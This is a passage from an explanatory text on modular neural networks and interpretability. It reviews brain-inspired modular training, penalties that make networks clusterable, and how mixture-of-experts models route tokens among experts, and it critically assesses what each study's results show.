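*Growing Brains* (2023) applied the method to recurrent networks that learned 20 simple tasks based on animal experiments. Many of the tasks share subtasks, so an efficient network would keep one group of neurons for each subtask and reuse it. The paper reports that structural and functional modules emerged together. This is a harder test than the two independent formulas, because the tasks need to share modules instead of each having its own.

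*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether BIMT also makes circuits easier to find. The study looked for neurons that detect closed loops in handwritten digits by comparing an 8 with a 3 and a 6 with a 5. It reports finding better and sparser circuits in less time. BIMT includes an L1 penalty, so the sparsity is partly a direct result of training, though the study also included networks trained with that penalty alone. The digits in each pair differ in more than their loops, so the circuit might not be a loop detector.

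Modules can form without an explicit penalty for wiring. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) added noise that grew with each neuron's activity. Deep nonlinear networks then became modular on tasks with separable parts, while a linear network without biases did not. The paper also reports better robustness and better generalization to new combinations. The noise could be a common cause of modularity and robustness, in which case making a network modular by another method might not make it robust.

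### Penalizing connections between clusters

A more direct approach is to penalize a network during training for being hard to divide. Filan and colleagues based their penalty on eigenvalues of the matrix used in spectral clustering, which are low when a network has nearly separate parts. They tested it on small networks trained on MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

| Training | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Test accuracy |
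|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| Ordinary, then pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, then pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues report that training with the penalty makes networks more clusterable, even relative to their shuffled versions, and they describe the loss of accuracy as small. The claim about clusterability holds only after pruning, since unpruned networks trained with the penalty were harder to divide than their shuffled versions. Among pruned networks, the penalty raised the error rate from 6.6% to 10.4%, an increase of more than half.

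They also used a method that needed less computation. Before training normally, they assigned each hidden neuron one of ten labels at random, multiplied weights between differently labelled neurons by 0.6 and multiplied the rest by 4.6. After pruning, the n-cut on full-size MNIST was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffles, and accuracy did not fall. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks. The random labels were unrelated to the task, so the low n-cut gives no reason to expect that each cluster learned a distinct function.

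Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, used a penalty on interaction between clusters, which they called an enmeshment loss. A simple penalty of this kind is

$$L + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{\text{between}} w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} w_{ij}^2},$$

where the upper sum covers only the weights that connect different clusters. In the rotated layer with weights of 2.5 and −0.5, the fraction is 0.5/13, or about 4%. Setting the two small weights to zero would reduce it to nothing, but the layer would then multiply both features by 2.5 instead of by 2 and 3. To satisfy the penalty without making errors, training would have to line the features up with the neurons. In that case a penalty on structure could also make individual neurons easier to interpret.

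The 2024 paper reported that clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the classes of CIFAR-10. Golechha withdrew its preprint in July 2025. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) initially made a similar claim for a wider set of networks. Its revised abstract still reports that circuits became smaller, but reports no increase in task specialization.

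As with the weight-sparse transformers, circuits can be smaller simply because connections are missing. Suppose two layers each have 20 neurons, divided into two clusters of ten. A fully connected network has 400 connections between the layers, while one without connections between clusters has 200. If every class uses both clusters, each circuit can shrink by half without either cluster specializing. A circuit with 200 connections may still be easier to study, but the clusters wouldn't allow someone to study one class at a time.

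A small weight between clusters can also carry a strong signal. As with the doubled activations earlier, multiplying a neuron's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it makes any connection from that neuron to another cluster look ten times weaker. Filan and colleagues rescaled the weights to a standard size when they trained with their penalty, so that this kind of scaling alone could not make the network appear modular.

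### How a mixture-of-experts model divides its work

A mixture-of-experts model is divided into modules from the start. In Salatiello's notation, a modular model computes $f(x)=g(r(x))$, where the router $r$ chooses which modules to use and $g$ combines their outputs. Hard routing turns each module either on or off, while soft routing uses every module to some degree, which makes training easier but requires more computation.

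Large language models usually combine the two. For each token, the router gives every expert in a layer a score, keeps the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs in proportion to weights derived from those scores. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the model keeps two. Their weights are

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1}\approx 0.73 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^1}{e^2+e^1}\approx 0.27 .$$

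The other two experts do not process that token. Because the weights vary smoothly with the scores, gradient descent can adjust the router through the selected experts.

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes a language model with eight experts per layer, two of which are active at a time. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues found no obvious division of experts by topic, such as one for biology and another for law. Routing followed the form of the text more closely. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, as did the spaces that indent code. Consecutive tokens also tended to go to the same expert. Training often rewards spreading work evenly among experts, which may discourage division by topic, since some topics are much more common than others.

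With only eight experts, each one has to handle many features. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 262,144 experts per layer. It builds each expert from parts that other experts also use, so the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. The paper reports that individual experts hold recognizable pieces of knowledge, and that switching off selected experts can remove knowledge of a subject or a programming language without damaging general performance. Switching experts off gives better evidence of specialization than looking at which texts activate them, because it tests what the model can no longer do. But because the experts share parts, they are not separate structural modules, and editing one expert's weights could change others.

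*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a model designed to have monosemantic neurons inside its experts. A layer of experts is equivalent to one very wide layer in which most neurons are off. MoE-X also makes activations sparse within each expert and favours experts whose activations are sparsest. On chess and ordinary text, it performed about as well as dense models, and its neurons were easier to interpret. These gains come from width and two kinds of sparsity as well as the division into experts, so they don't show that an ordinary mixture-of-experts model would have monosemantic neurons.

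*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) studied the question in toy models with known features. Models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time represented features more monosemantically. This fits the earlier explanation of superposition, because an expert that receives only some of the inputs may have fewer features to represent. Its neurons can still be polysemantic if the router sends it more features than it has dimensions.

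A statistical pattern in the routing is not enough to identify a functional module. In a mixture-of-experts model, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* grouped inputs by the experts they activated and looked for attention heads that were active together within each group. One set of heads passed a careful test against random groupings of the inputs. But removing those heads improved the model's predictions, most of all on inputs outside the group that had revealed them, so they were not a circuit that helped with that group's inputs.

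### What passes between separate modules

Dividing a network into modules doesn't remove superposition from the activations they share. If a router reads from a layer with superposition, interference between features can make it choose the wrong expert. Suppose the layer represents five features as a pentagon, and the router sends each input to the expert for the feature with the highest reading. The router chooses correctly when only one feature is present. But when features 1 and 3 are present together, feature 2 has the highest reading, as in the earlier table, so the router chooses the expert for feature 2 even though that feature is absent. This happens even though no weight connects that expert to the other four.

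Counting the connections between modules can also understate how much information they exchange. Two connections from one module to another could carry five features, as the pentagon's two neurons do. An n-cut would show a narrow link between the modules, but explaining the second module would require identifying all five features it receives. This problem arises at every layer of a transformer, because the experts all read from and add to the same residual stream.

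A modular architecture might not learn to divide a task correctly among its modules. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested this on data generated from several known rules, so that the ideal solution would use one module for each rule. Models that were given the correct module to use benefited from this division, especially when there were many rules. Models that had to learn which module to use often fell well short of it, leaving some modules unused or spreading one rule across several.

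The comparison was possible because Mittal and colleagues had chosen the rules. Nobody knows the ideal way to divide a language model into modules, so a researcher has to propose a job for each module and test it. The double-addition experiment shows how to run such a test. Removing one group of weights left the network unable to compute one sum but still able to compute the other, and keeping only that group had the opposite effect.
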